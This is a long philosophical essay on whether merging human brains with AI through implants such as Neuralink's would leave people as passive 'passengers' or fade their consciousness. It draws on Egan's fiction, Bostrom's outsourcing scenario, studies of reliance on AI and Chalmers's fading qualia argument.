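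In interviews, Musk has described the AI as a third layer of the brain. The first is the limbic system, a group of older structures involved in emotion and drives. The second is the cortex, which does most of our planning and reasoning. He thinks phones and computers already form a crude third layer, but typing and reading make it slow to use. He also points out that the cortex hasn't replaced the simpler limbic system, and that much of its activity goes toward satisfying limbic drives. An even more intelligent AI layer might likewise keep and serve both.

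Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future (G-Rated Version)*, an enthusiastic explainer, describes the brain's history as a series of new "bosses", each of which joined the older ones. This fits Musk's picture, though in the same account the cortex soon becomes the boss that early humans rely on for hunting, toolmaking and cooperation. The older layers also had an advantage that an implant's owner would lack, because evolution shaped the cortex and the limbic system together in animals that needed both to survive, whereas an AI can run without a brain.

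Altman, the head of OpenAI, argues in his 2017 essay *The Merge* that humans have already begun to merge with machines, because phones direct what we do and social media feeds determine how we feel. The merge could continue through electrodes in the brain or close friendship with a chatbot. He calls it "probably our best-case scenario", since two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. Otherwise, he suggests, humanity may turn out to be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence", like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Altman has sounded less radical more recently. Torres quotes his statement in May that OpenAI wants to build tools that "augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them", but doubts that it reflects his longer-term hopes (*The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, 2026).

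At the TED 2026 conference in Vancouver, the entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix predicted that people would see a colleague get an implant, hold out for a while, as they did with the smartphone, and then give in. "The advantages of integration will be hard to compete with," he said, as quoted by SoylentNews (2026). Schneider called the idea that people must merge with AI to survive "very twisted". In September 2026 the inventor Ray Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a start-up that wants to send nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and control them with magnetic coils in a cap. The company is still experimenting on mice. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Kurzweil regards the smartphone as a barrier between people and the power of AI, and wants to merge AI with the brain.

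These arguments give reason to expect a human joined to an AI to outperform a human alone. They give much less reason to expect the human to contribute anything to the result, or the pair to outperform the AI alone.

### What Neuralink and Merge Labs aim at

Neuralink's immediate aims are medical. Vance's *LIFE* magazine story *The Merge* describes its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, whom an accident had paralysed from the neck down. In January 2024 a robot sewed threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex. The electrodes detect the activity that accompanies an intended movement, so he can move a cursor by thinking about where it should go. He chooses what to do with the cursor, and the AI does not supply his thoughts.

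In an interview reported by Axios' *Elon Musk*, Musk described Neuralink's long-term aspiration as "a symbiosis with artificial intelligence" that would stop governments and large corporations from monopolizing intelligence. According to UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*, the company plans to begin implanting healthy people by 2030, so that they can operate computers and talk to chatbots by thought.

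The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup* reports that Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, says it wants to combine biological and artificial intelligence. The company raised $252 million in seed funding, part of it from OpenAI, and plans to use ultrasound instead of electrodes. Inc. Russia reports that its goals also include restoring lost functions, keeping brains healthy, extending perception and creativity, and communicating with billions of neurons. By comparison, Neuralink's 2019 device had a little over 3,000 electrodes. UNIAN reports that Altman has said he wouldn't have anything implanted in his own head, though he would like to be able to think of a question and have ChatGPT answer.

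Neither company proposes to turn its customers into passengers. The worry is that they might become passengers anyway if the technology succeeded.

### How a person could become a passenger

In one hypothetical case, a lawyer has an implant that connects her to an AI. At first she uses it like a phone, silently asking questions and receiving answers in words. Engineers then widen the connection, and the answers begin to arrive as thoughts she doesn't need to read. The AI improves every year while her cortex stays much the same, until its judgment is better than hers on contracts, then on negotiations, and eventually on whether to take a case. By then, most of the thinking that guides her career happens on a server and her brain receives the conclusions, though her brain is intact and she still enjoys winning.

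The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he fully supports implants for disabled people and thinks merging with AI could at first make a person superhuman, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk's Neuralink 'Incredible Technology' Can Make Humans 'Superhuman,' Says AI Expert*. But a combined system needs its human part only while that part adds something. Once he is no longer smarter or more creative than the AI, he said, "the system finds me as a biological bottleneck."

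A simple calculation shows how this could happen without anyone wanting to exclude her. Suppose the lawyer and the AI each estimate what a case is worth. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent. If her errors typically have size *h* and the AI's have size *a*, the most accurate weighted average gives her estimate a weight of

*w* = *a*² / (*a*² + *h*²)

When her estimate and the AI's are equally accurate, hers gets half the weight. When the AI's errors are a third the size of hers, her estimate gets a tenth of the weight, and when they are a tenth the size, it gets about one per cent. If the AI already accounts for everything she knows, the best weight for her estimate is zero. An engineer who only wanted accurate answers would gradually remove her from the calculation.

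The formula applies when she and the AI are both trying to find the right answer to the same question, but it does not apply in the same way to what she wants. A taxi passenger does none of the driving but still chooses the destination, and the lawyer could likewise let the AI run her cases while she decided what sort of career to have. This is the most attractive version of going along for the ride. It is less secure if the connection also carries signals into her brain, because the AI could then change what she wants. Altman's own examples illustrate this danger, since he complains that social media feeds already determine how people feel and that he finds the algorithms very hard to resist.

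### Ten bits a second

Musk's argument for an implant depends on bandwidth. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), estimate that people think and act at about 10 bits a second. A fast typist manages 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister find similar rates in a range of other tasks, including memory contests and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The senses, by contrast, take in roughly a billion bits a second.

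If a person can produce only about 10 bits a second, a faster connection to a computer will not help her produce more. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through an implant at about this rate, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead. Similarly, the computer scientist Toby Walsh told Verdict in 2019 that our eyes already take in information very quickly and that most of us can speak, type or write as fast as we can think.

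This is a problem for anyone who hopes to keep up with AI through a wider connection. If all the information has to pass through the person's own slow thinking, the extra bandwidth is mostly wasted. If the information bypasses her thinking, the combined system can run much faster, but she won't be able to follow most of what it does. At 10 bits a second, she would produce 36,000 bits of decisions in an hour, less than the text of a short magazine article takes up on an ordinary computer.

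The estimate measures how quickly people choose among possible actions, and is a poor guide to how much they experience. Someone glancing at a crowded beach may experience far more than they could report in a second. The estimate also comes from people using ordinary senses and muscles, and nobody has ruled out that an implant could raise the limit. However, very different tasks give similar rates, which suggests that fingers and tongues are not the main cause.

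### Three kinds of passenger

The word "passenger" can describe someone who has lost control and knows it, someone who feels in control but contributes nothing, or someone who has been cut out of the system. All three appear in *Learning to Be Me* (Egan, 1995), a science fiction story that Schneider uses to argue against merging with AI.

In the story, nearly everyone has a small computer called the jewel in their skull. It receives the same sensory signals as the brain, and a device called the teacher compares the jewel's thoughts with the brain's and adjusts the jewel whenever they differ. Most people have "the switch" in their early thirties, before their brains decline. In this operation, surgeons connect the jewel to the body in place of the brain. For a week a computer checks that the jewel and the brain are still sending the same signals, and then the surgeons discard the brain.

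The narrator puts off the operation for years. Two months before his appointment, he is shopping online and decides to order apples, but his fingers go past them and order pineapples. He can't shout or look away. He assumes that the jewel has taken over from his brain, then realizes that it couldn't have done so without surgery, and that he is the jewel. The teacher has broken down, and he has never controlled the body.

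For those two months the narrator is a passenger who knows he has lost control. He resembles Searle's patient, who hears his own voice report things he can't see, but the narrator's experience is as rich as ever. Swimming horrifies him because he feels every stroke and can't alter any of them. An attached AI could put a person in this position only if it controlled her speech and movements, not if it merely supplied her with ideas. *Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) discusses a related fear from cyberpunk fiction, that governments or companies could hack people's thoughts or cut off their access to their implants.

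MIT Media Lab's *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* tries to model outside interference of this kind. It uses a language model in place of the human because nobody can yet run the experiment on people. A second system, the "AI-Symbiont", reads the model's internal activity, finds patterns that distinguish one kind of processing from another, and strengthens or weakens them while the model works. Pushing the activity in a direction that suited the task improved performance, but pushing it in an unsuitable direction reduced performance by a larger amount. This is a reasonable warning about badly aimed stimulation, but it is weak evidence about brains. A trained language model is already tuned to do well, so there may be more ways to make it worse than better. The result also provides no evidence about what a person would feel.

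Before the teacher failed, Egan's narrator was a passenger who felt in control. For twenty-eight years his body did what he decided to do, because the teacher kept correcting his decisions to match the brain's. He had no reason to suspect that he contributed nothing to his body's actions.

Experiments on brain-computer interfaces suggest that real people could make a milder version of this mistake. In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (2015), Nathan Evans and colleagues had people control an action through decoded brain activity, and sometimes altered the visual feedback so that it didn't match what the decoder had read. People usually felt less in control when the two differed. But when the alteration corrected an action they were controlling badly, they could feel more in control, and larger corrections could strengthen that feeling. In *Sense of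 agency for intracortical brain–machine interfaces* (2022), Andrea Serino and colleagues studied one paralysed person with an implant in the motor cortex. They varied whether the feedback matched the decoded command, and found that activity in the motor cortex reflected the person's sense of control as well as the commands.

In these studies, the feeling of control depended heavily on whether the outcome matched what the person was trying to do. An AI that guessed people's intentions well and carried them out better than they could might therefore leave them feeling fully in control. Both studies concern simple movements, and neither shows that people would make the same mistake about a long chain of reasoning. Someone who instantly receives the answer to a hard problem may well notice that she didn't work it out.

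In some brain–computer interfaces, AI already shares control with the user. Kao's *Brain–Computer Interface Control With Artificial Intelligence Copilots*, a 2025 study from his laboratory at UCLA, tested three people without disabilities and one who was paralysed. They wore caps that recorded the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. In one task, they moved a cursor to targets and held it there, while an AI copilot inferred which target they wanted and helped them reach it. The paralysed participant hit targets at 3.9 times his rate without the copilot. In another task, participants used a robotic arm to move four blocks to new positions, and the copilot used a camera to locate the blocks. The paralysed participant finished in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not complete the task without it.

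He decided where the blocks should go, so he was not a passenger. The copilot made up for a noisy signal from his scalp and helped him do something he wanted to do but otherwise couldn't. But the same design could work with less and less input from the person. As copilots get better at predicting intentions, an observer who sees only the finished task will find it harder to tell how much of it the person directed.

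The third kind of passenger is the brain after the switch. The narrator, who is the jewel, now controls the body, and the brain spends a week unable to move it before surgeons scrape the brain out. He suspects that the hospital noticed that he and the brain had diverged and quietly got rid of the only witness. An AI company wouldn't have to do anything so dramatic. If the combined system worked better without consulting the person, the company could stop sending her information and waiting for her answers.

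Her fate would then depend on whether she or the AI controlled her body. If she did, she would return to an ordinary life, though it might be difficult if she had forgotten how to manage without the AI. If the AI did, she might be as helpless as Egan's narrator. If her brain died while the AI continued to act as her, there would be experiences only if the AI had them. In that case, becoming a passenger would have led to the loss of consciousness that people fear from replacement.

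*Philosophy professor argues that an implanted tool like Neuralink's will be "Suicide for the mind."* quotes a *Financial Times* article in which Schneider used the story. She argues that the jewel can't be you because your brain and consciousness exist alongside it, and it is implausible that your consciousness would jump into the jewel when your brain was destroyed. She concludes that by having your brain removed "you inadvertently killed yourself".

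That argument is about identity. Egan's jewel is conscious, since it narrates the story, so the switch ends one person's experience without leaving an unconscious body behind. The jewel also only imitates the brain, whereas the AI that Musk and Altman envision would be much more capable. The story therefore applies to their proposals best as a warning that a smooth partnership with an AI doesn't assure a person that she will still be there at the end.

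### Is the brain already a passenger?

A defender of merging can reply that most of what the brain does is already unconscious. You don't experience the calculations that tell you how far away a cup is, and when you remember a forgotten name, you don't know where it came from. Zheng and Meister's figures support this, since the senses take in about a hundred million times as much information as people act on. The defender can conclude that people are already passengers if receiving results from processes they can't observe is enough to make them so.

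This is a good reply to anyone who claims that relying on an AI would by itself make a person less conscious. It is less reassuring about what she would be conscious *of*, because some thinking is itself an experience. A chess player notices a threat, is tempted by a sacrifice, imagines the reply and feels a small shock when she sees the flaw. If an implant gave her the best move at once, she would experience knowing it without the experience of finding it. She might be just as awake and feel just as much pleasure, but she would have lost an activity she valued.

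The AI also differs from her unconscious processes in what shapes it. Those processes draw on her memories and habits, and her conscious thinking changes them in turn, as when a pianist practises a passage until she can play it without thinking. A company could change the AI overnight, even if nothing had happened in her life. An AI that learned only from her and stayed under her control would be more like her own unconscious processes.

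### The AI as part of the person

Andy Clark and David Chalmers offer a more ambitious reply in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, as someone else would remember it. They argue that the notebook serves as his memory, so Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. On this view, an AI that is always available and that a person relies on without hesitation could be part of her mind. Its thinking would then be hers, and using it would make her no more a passenger than remembering an address does.

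The comparison works well for an implant that stores facts, but less well for one that makes plans. Otto's notebook serves purposes he already has and holds information he accepted when he wrote it down. The lawyer's AI would reach new conclusions and increasingly decide what to do with them. If it did nearly all the thinking in the combined system, one could just as easily call her part of the AI.

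Clark and Chalmers's main argument is also about beliefs, not experiences. One can accept it without thinking that Otto's notebook feels anything. So the AI's reasoning could belong to the lawyer's mind, in their sense, without her experiencing any of it. Turner and Schneider make a similar distinction about survival. They count phones, diaries and brain-computer interfaces as external tools that can enhance thinking, and conclude that digital records of a person's life can strengthen that person's psychological continuity. They think chips inside the brain raise further problems, including whether a chip can support consciousness.

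### If the AI is conscious too

The passenger argument usually assumes that the AI feels nothing or that its experiences are separate from the person's. At fourteen, Egan's narrator decides that as long as the jewel and the brain receive the same signals and think the same thoughts, there is only one consciousness, which has a spare part, like a person with two kidneys. If he were right, neither the brain nor the jewel would be a passenger.

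His theory requires the two to stay synchronized, so it no longer holds once the teacher breaks. An AI worth merging with would never be synchronized with the brain, because it is supposed to think of things the brain can't. The AI and the brain would have to form one experience in some other way, perhaps as the two halves of the brain normally do.

The exclusion rule in integrated information theory specifies when this would happen. If the links between a brain and suitable hardware were weak, the brain would remain conscious by itself. If the links became strong enough to make the whole more integrated than the brain, the whole would become the conscious entity and the brain would no longer have its own experience. The AI's thinking might then be part of what that larger subject experienced, but the person who wanted to keep up might no longer be there to experience it. An ordinary digital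 computer would probably not become part of the conscious whole, because the theory treats it as too fragmented.

Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance covers only functional copies of conscious systems, and a brain joined to a superhuman AI isn't a copy of anything known to be conscious. A functionalist would need a further theory to say whether the brain and the AI shared one experience, each had its own, or only the brain had one.

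If the person and the AI were separate subjects, either could be the passenger, depending on which one had control. In Egan's story, the jewel spends its life obeying a body it can't move. By the end, it is free of the brain and thinks of the man who died as a pale shadow, whose inner life may never have been anything like its own.

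## Outsourcing mental functions until nothing conscious remains

A passenger still has her own brain to keep her conscious, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes a process that could remove this protection. In his scenario, people have learned to upload their minds. Some uploads make many copies of themselves, while engineers work out how to isolate single abilities and connect them to other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more and spread.

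An upload can then save money by replacing its own abilities with rented modules. It rents an arithmetic module to do its accounts and a language module to put its thoughts into words. Eventually it hires an executive module, which reads its goals and manages its affairs better than it could. Each choice is sensible, but after enough of them only a bundle of rented services remains. The bundle can still earn money and design new technology, but perhaps neither the whole nor any part of it experiences anything.

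Some uploads would prefer to keep thinking for themselves. Bostrom compares these hobbyists to people who grow their own vegetables or knit their own cardigans, and he expects more efficient uploads to outcompete them. A small difference in efficiency would be enough. Suppose hobbyists and uploads that outsource their thinking start out equally numerous, but the hobbyists make one per cent fewer copies each round. After *n* rounds there are 0.99ⁿ hobbyists for every outsourcer. Hobbyists make up about 27 per cent of the population after 100 rounds and about one in 23,000 after 1,000. Copying software is quick, so 1,000 rounds might not take long.

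The hobbyists could become a smaller share of the population without dying out. They die out only if they have to compete for what they live on. Slate Star Codex, a blog that takes up Bostrom's argument, assumes that they do, and that any initial wealth protects them only until they use it up or others copy or steal it. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's later book, is more hopeful about biological humans, and suggests that they could do quite well if they had investments, kept most of their property and didn't multiply too fast. An upload with a secure income could likewise keep doing her own arithmetic indefinitely, but she would have to protect that income from rivals who spent everything they had on competing.

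In the later book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines this ending in a society full of intricate and intelligent structures with nobody there to benefit, which he calls "a Disneyland with no children". The economist Robin Hanson, who has studied what an economy of uploads might be like, advises people to look at such a future from its residents' point of view before rejecting it. That is good advice about a society whose members enjoy things we would find strange, but it doesn't help with Bostrom's extreme case, in which the residents have no point of view.

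The argument needs four premises.

1. Mental functions can be separated and bought from outside suppliers.
2. The most efficient modules, and the systems built from them, are not conscious.
3. Consciousness gives no competitive advantage that these systems lack.
4. Nobody coordinates to stop the trend.

### Separating the functions

Brain damage can impair some mental functions while leaving others intact. Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, describe people with damage around the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, who can't remember new experiences but can still learn new physical skills. These people are conscious, so a person can lose a major function without losing experience. But no patient has lost every function one at a time, and it is much harder to imagine separating judgment from everything else a person knows and wants.

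Bostrom acknowledges in *Superintelligence* that a mathematics module might have to be tailored to a particular language module, and both to a particular executive module. Outsourcing would then hardly work, and the most efficient unit might be something like a whole human mind. The uploads in Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) stay whole for a similar reason, since he assumes that engineers can copy a brain but don't understand it well enough to do more than adjust it slightly. Bostrom responds to the problem of tailored modules by saying that human-like minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, and perhaps not even for those. His response keeps the scenario possible but gives little idea of how likely it is.

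Outsourcing mental functions also affects a living person differently from an upload. An upload pays for computing power, so it saves money by deleting an ability it no longer uses. A woman who lets an AI do her accounts can't save money by getting rid of the part of her cortex that used to do them. Outsourcing alone would leave her with an underused brain and plenty of conscious experience. To lose consciousness as in Bostrom's scenario, she would also have to upload herself or have the idle tissue removed.

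### Would the assembled system be conscious?

Someone who accepts Chalmers's fading qualia argument can still worry about outsourcing, because organizational invariance applies only when a mind's functional organization stays the same, and outsourcing changes it. An arithmetic module, for example, replaces an upload's clumsy way of adding with a better method.

Chalmers's reasoning about Joe doesn't easily extend to this case either. Unlike Joe, an upload that outsources its thinking changes how it functions with every purchase, and its beliefs about itself may change too. Its experience could therefore fade without leaving a healthy, rational mind badly mistaken about what it feels.

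Theories of consciousness differ on whether the resulting system would be conscious. If the modules exchanged only brief requests and answers, cutting those links might make little difference, so the whole would probably not be conscious under integrated information theory. Global workspace theory ties consciousness to a process that makes information available to many specialized systems at once. A group of modules that shared their results this way might qualify, in which case outsourcing would produce a new conscious system, perhaps a very large one.

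Manufacturers might also prefer unconscious modules. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider (2019) writes that forcing conscious machines to work could amount to slavery, so companies may decide to "engineer consciousness out". She adds that nobody knows whether engineers can put consciousness into a machine or take it out, and that it could be an inevitable by-product of sophisticated computation. Companies can also avoid accusations of slavery more cheaply by selling modules that never talk about feelings, which would protect their reputations whether or not the modules felt anything.

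### Consciousness as a design ceiling

In her interview with Horgan, Schneider suggests that if microchips can't support experience, consciousness may be "a sort of design ceiling on human intelligence augmentation". People who wanted to stay conscious would have to stop replacing brain tissue at some point, while AI could keep improving, so the most intelligent beings on Earth might not be conscious. She also worries that people will feel pressure to get implants to stay competitive at work or college, which would push them towards the ceiling.

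How intelligent a person can become without replacing her conscious brain tissue depends on what living tissue can do. In her Nautilus essay *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2020), Schneider notes that neurons are much slower than transistors, but she also imagines a mind becoming superintelligent through purely biological enhancement. A person could also leave her conscious tissue alone and attach a faster system to it, though she might end up only observing what that system does.

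The ceiling could exist even if consciousness were useful. Hauliers switched from horses to lorries even though a horse could find its own way home and an early lorry couldn't. Similarly, a conscious mind could have an advantage over an unconscious one and still lose to it on speed and cost.

Schneider's essay also gives a reason why a superintelligence might lack consciousness, whatever it is made of. In people, consciousness is associated with new tasks that need attention and focus, whereas an experienced driver on a familiar road can rely mostly on unconscious processing. Schneider suggests that a superintelligence would already be an expert at everything, so it might be more efficient without consciousness.

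The driver is still conscious, though, and her skill frees her attention for other things, such as what to have for dinner. A superintelligence also probably would not run out of new problems, especially in the economy Bostrom describes. One commenter on Slate Star Codex argues that competing agents will always have to decide under uncertainty, because each agent's opponents get smarter as it does. Fierce competition would therefore keep producing the unfamiliar situations in which people need to concentrate.

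### What consciousness might be for

If consciousness helps people deal with unfamiliar situations, perhaps competition would preserve it. According to global workspace theory, it helps because conscious information reaches many mental processes at once. This would explain how someone who smells smoke in a hotel can combine the smell with her memory of the corridor, a sign she read earlier and a plan for waking her children, even if she has never been in a hotel fire.

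This explains the use of access consciousness, the wide availability of information for reasoning, action and report. Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself. Fitch and colleagues say the two may be aspects of a single biological phenomenon, but leave open whether one can extend further than the other. In *What the functions of consciousness are depends on what one thinks consciousness is*, LeDoux (2025) distinguishes three kinds of human consciousness and argues that each may have its own function. An unconscious system in Bostrom's economy could have as much access as it needed, provided access doesn't bring experience with it.

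The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey (2025) argues in *Phenomenal consciousness* that animals had a global workspace long before any of them had felt experience. He bases his picture of the earlier animals on blindsight. People with this condition have damage to the visual cortex and say they see nothing in part of their field of view, but when researchers press them to guess, they can often locate or identify things there better than chance.

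Blindsight shows that vision can guide some actions without the person reporting any experience. It is weaker evidence that experience is dispensable, because the patients do much worse than people with normal sight and rarely use the information unprompted. Either the missing experience or the missing cortex might explain this. The philosopher Ian Phillips argues that the patients do see consciously, but very poorly, and are reluctant to call it seeing. Humphrey himself thinks that felt experience brought animals crucial psychological benefits by giving them a conscious self.

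Fitch and colleagues argue that experience in general matters to behaviour. Natural selection can act only on effects outside the mind, so if experience evolved because it did something that nothing else in the animal could do, an animal without it would behave differently. Their example is pain. If the painfulness of an injury is necessary for learning to avoid the place where it happened, an animal that felt nothing might still cry out when injured but later return to the same place.

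The argument is sound, but it concerns what an animal can do with the parts it has, and engineers can use other parts. A robot vacuum cleaner can mark on its map where it got stuck and avoid that spot next time, presumably without suffering. An animal's pain does much more, since the animal has to weigh the injury against hunger, fear and the needs of its young. Still, the example shows why performing a useful function doesn't guarantee experience. Brains might use experience to perform the function even if there are other ways to perform it. Consciousness would be safe from competition only if every method without experience were impossible or took more resources, and nothing known about animals establishes that.

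Some proposed benefits of consciousness would even be disadvantages in Bostrom's economy. In *The value of consciousness*, Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues (2025) argue that experience allows organisms to act for reasons of their own, beyond those evolution gave them, and sometimes to their own detriment. A person might spend a year learning the cello because she loves the sound. If that freedom is what experience adds, an employer who wanted only output would have reason to choose workers that lack consciousness.

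Consciousness could also have no function. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* describes epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness is a by-product of brain activity with no effects of its own. The article adopts the hypothesis that consciousness does have a function, while acknowledging that there is no definitive answer. If epiphenomenalism is true, consciousness would not necessarily disappear as modules replaced parts of the brain, but its survival would depend on whether efficient modules happened to produce it too. Similarly, bones are white because of what they are made of, although the colour does nothing for the skeleton, and a steel replacement needn't be white.

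### Competition and control

Bostrom's scenario also requires competition to continue without limits. He thinks that, under some conditions, only a globally coordinated policy could stop competition from eliminating everything we value. According to Slate Star Codex, a single power is more likely to end up in control. That power could protect conscious minds if it cared about them, or get rid of them even without market competition.

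### Studies of people who rely on AI

People already hand over writing, programming and parts of medical diagnosis to AI, and researchers have begun to measure the effects on skill, memory and engagement. These studies don't test whether a person is conscious, and all the participants plainly were.

The best-known study is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT. They asked 54 people to write short essays in three sessions. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and the rest had no help. The researchers recorded brain activity with electrodes on the scalp and estimated how strongly signals at different sites influenced one another. These connections were strongest in the unaided writers and weakest in the ChatGPT users. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had trouble quoting from the essay they had just written, compared with two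 in each of the other groups. Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which ChatGPT users wrote alone and unaided writers used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker connections than practised unaided writers.

Stankovic and colleagues published a comment criticizing the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings, and inconsistencies in how Kosmyna's team reported the results. The finding about quotations is easy to believe, since people remember sentences better when they have composed them. The brain recordings are harder to interpret because pasting and editing text is a different task from composing it, so brain activity should differ even if the tool does no lasting harm. Weaker brain connectivity while someone writes an essay is also not a sign that their conscious experience is fading.

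A randomized experiment gives better evidence about learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, those with the assistant averaged about 50 per cent and the others about 67 per cent. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster. Some participants who asked it for explanations learned well, so the loss depended partly on which work people gave the assistant.

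Experienced workers may lose skills too. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it. The researchers didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so changes in workload or in the patients could explain some of the fall. If reliance on AI did cause it, the doctors could probably recover the skill with practice, but an upload that had deleted its own abilities would have nothing left to practise with.

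## Whether a person would notice consciousness fading

A performance test can reveal that a doctor has lost a skill, but it would not reveal that a patient's experience had faded during gradual replacement. Only the patient might detect that loss, and Chalmers's fading qualia argument relies on the claim that she would. He therefore rejects as implausible the case of Joe, a hypothetical man partway through replacement who sees faded pink but sincerely reports bright red.

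Chalmers does not claim that nobody can be badly wrong about their own experience. His premise is narrower:

*A conscious being that reasons normally, is paying attention and has no functional fault is not wrong about nearly everything it experiences.*

Chalmers bases the premise on the minds we know. It allows for ordinary errors, such as mistaking hunger for anxiety, and for patients whose illness makes them misjudge what they can see. It does not apply to Robot, the all-silicon isomorph, if Robot is unconscious.

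An opponent can deny the premise, or accept it and describe a way of losing experience in which no conscious person is ever badly mistaken.

### Trusting the reports made along the way

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, argues that the premise should not persuade the people Chalmers wants to convince. They suspect that Robot feels nothing, although it describes the vivid uniforms exactly as Chalmers would, so they already think that a system organized like a person can give such descriptions falsely. They can hardly trust the same words from a system one neuron short of Robot. Further back in the series, a system that might still have a little experience differs only slightly from a neighbour that has none. The doubters trust Chalmers at one end and distrust Robot at the other, and the thought experiment gives them no more reason to trust the systems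 in between than to distrust them.

Even if genuine introspection is never wrong, a doubter can still say that Robot only produces the words without introspecting, and ask how anyone knows that Joe is introspecting.

Schwitzgebel also explains how Joe could go wrong. Suppose that a module in the brain handles introspection by querying other regions. If chips have replaced the region for seeing colour, they answer a query about red with the signal that living tissue would have sent, and the module produces the judgement that Joe is experiencing red. Similarly, someone with excellent eyesight would mistake a red tree for a green one if a device in front of the tree turned its red light green. Schwitzgebel calls the module a cartoon, but any more realistic process would also receive its usual signals from the chips.

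Chalmers can reply that the doubters can consistently distrust Robot and trust Joe, because by hypothesis Joe is conscious and Robot isn't, and the premise concerns conscious beings. This fairly answers the complaint about where to stop trusting, but it does not refute the explanation of how a conscious being could be misled.

He could also object that the explanation proves too much, because if the module answers "red" whenever the right signal arrives, our own judgments seem to depend on signals and not on experience. A biological naturalist can reply that in a living brain the experience is part of the process that sends the signal, so the judgment is normally reliable. It would stop being reliable if an AI component sent the same signal without the experience, just as a cashier who checks banknotes for a watermark is reliable until someone forges the watermark.

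If she is right, the good record of human introspection is little evidence about Joe. That record comes entirely from people with living brains, in which the signal and the experience always occurred together. We would have the same record whether or not one could occur without the other in silicon.

In an earlier post, *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) argued that it is not at all absurd for introspection to miss a difference when the rest of the brain receives the same signals. A commenter sided with Chalmers, pointing out that he claims only that the scenario is implausible. But if chips can mislead introspection in the way Schwitzgebel describes, someone who starts out neutral about silicon has little reason to find Joe's mistake implausible. The same difficulty affects Schneider's chip test, which also relies on the reports of a person whose brain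 has been partly replaced.

Schwitzgebel does not reject Chalmers's conclusion. He agrees that it would be more elegant to treat every system in the series as conscious and accurate about its own consciousness, and he has his own argument, about aliens, that consciousness doesn't require the materials we are made of. But he objects that anyone who doubts the conclusion suspects that nature may be inelegant on this point.

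### Whether Joe has a fault

In *The border between seeing and thinking* (2023), Block similarly criticizes the claim that nothing is wrong with Joe. According to Mogensen, Block thinks it natural to say that Joe has a functional pathology, because the processes he uses to introspect are misfiring completely. Chalmers says that Joe's processes work as well as his own, since he and Joe have the same functional organization. Block replies that this assumes the point in dispute, because it counts something as a fault only if a difference in functional organization produces it.

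The disagreement depends on what counts as a fault. If a process is sound whenever it has its normal causes and effects, then Joe's processes are sound. But the familiar cases only weakly support the premise under this definition, because in all of them the processes with normal causes and effects were also part of a living brain. If introspection is sound only when it tracks experience, then the premise is almost certainly true, but it does not rule Joe out because he does not meet its conditions.

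Chalmers's best response is to describe Joe's condition without calling it a fault. Joe holds sensible conversations, draws good inferences and shows no sign of a psychiatric disorder. It would be strange for such a person to be so wrong about his current experience. Mogensen agrees that Joe's case is bizarre and says he would not be surprised if someone found a way to repair the premise. However, people who think silicon is the wrong material for consciousness already expect strange results from putting it in a brain.

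### If experience stopped at once

Someone who loses all experience in an instant is never a conscious being with false beliefs about their experience, so the premise doesn't exclude a sudden loss. Chalmers has to exclude it separately, by arguing that nature contains no such jumps. In *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, an unpublished draft, Aides offers the counterexample of a vase hanging from a rope. If someone cuts the rope fibre by fibre, at some point it breaks and the vase smashes.

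The example shows that a small cut can have a dramatic effect, which Chalmers accepts. But the vase passes through every height on its way to the floor, so its fall is also an example of the continuous change he describes.

Sebastián and Martínez (2024) proposed a more exact model, which Mogensen discusses. Let *H* be how vivid a person's experience is, and let *L* correspond to the number of active neurons. Vividness changes at the rate

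d*H*/d*t* = *LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵

Vividness settles where this rate is zero. When *L* is 2, a vivid experience settles at about 1.41. That level falls to 1 as *L* falls to 0, and to about 0.71 as *L* reaches −¼. Below −¼, vividness can settle only at zero. Losing one more neuron could therefore take someone from fairly vivid experience to none.

Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that vividness follows an equation of this kind. Even if it does, *H* passes through every value between 0.71 and zero as it falls, and the model does not determine how long that takes without further assumptions. During that time, the person would be in Joe's position.

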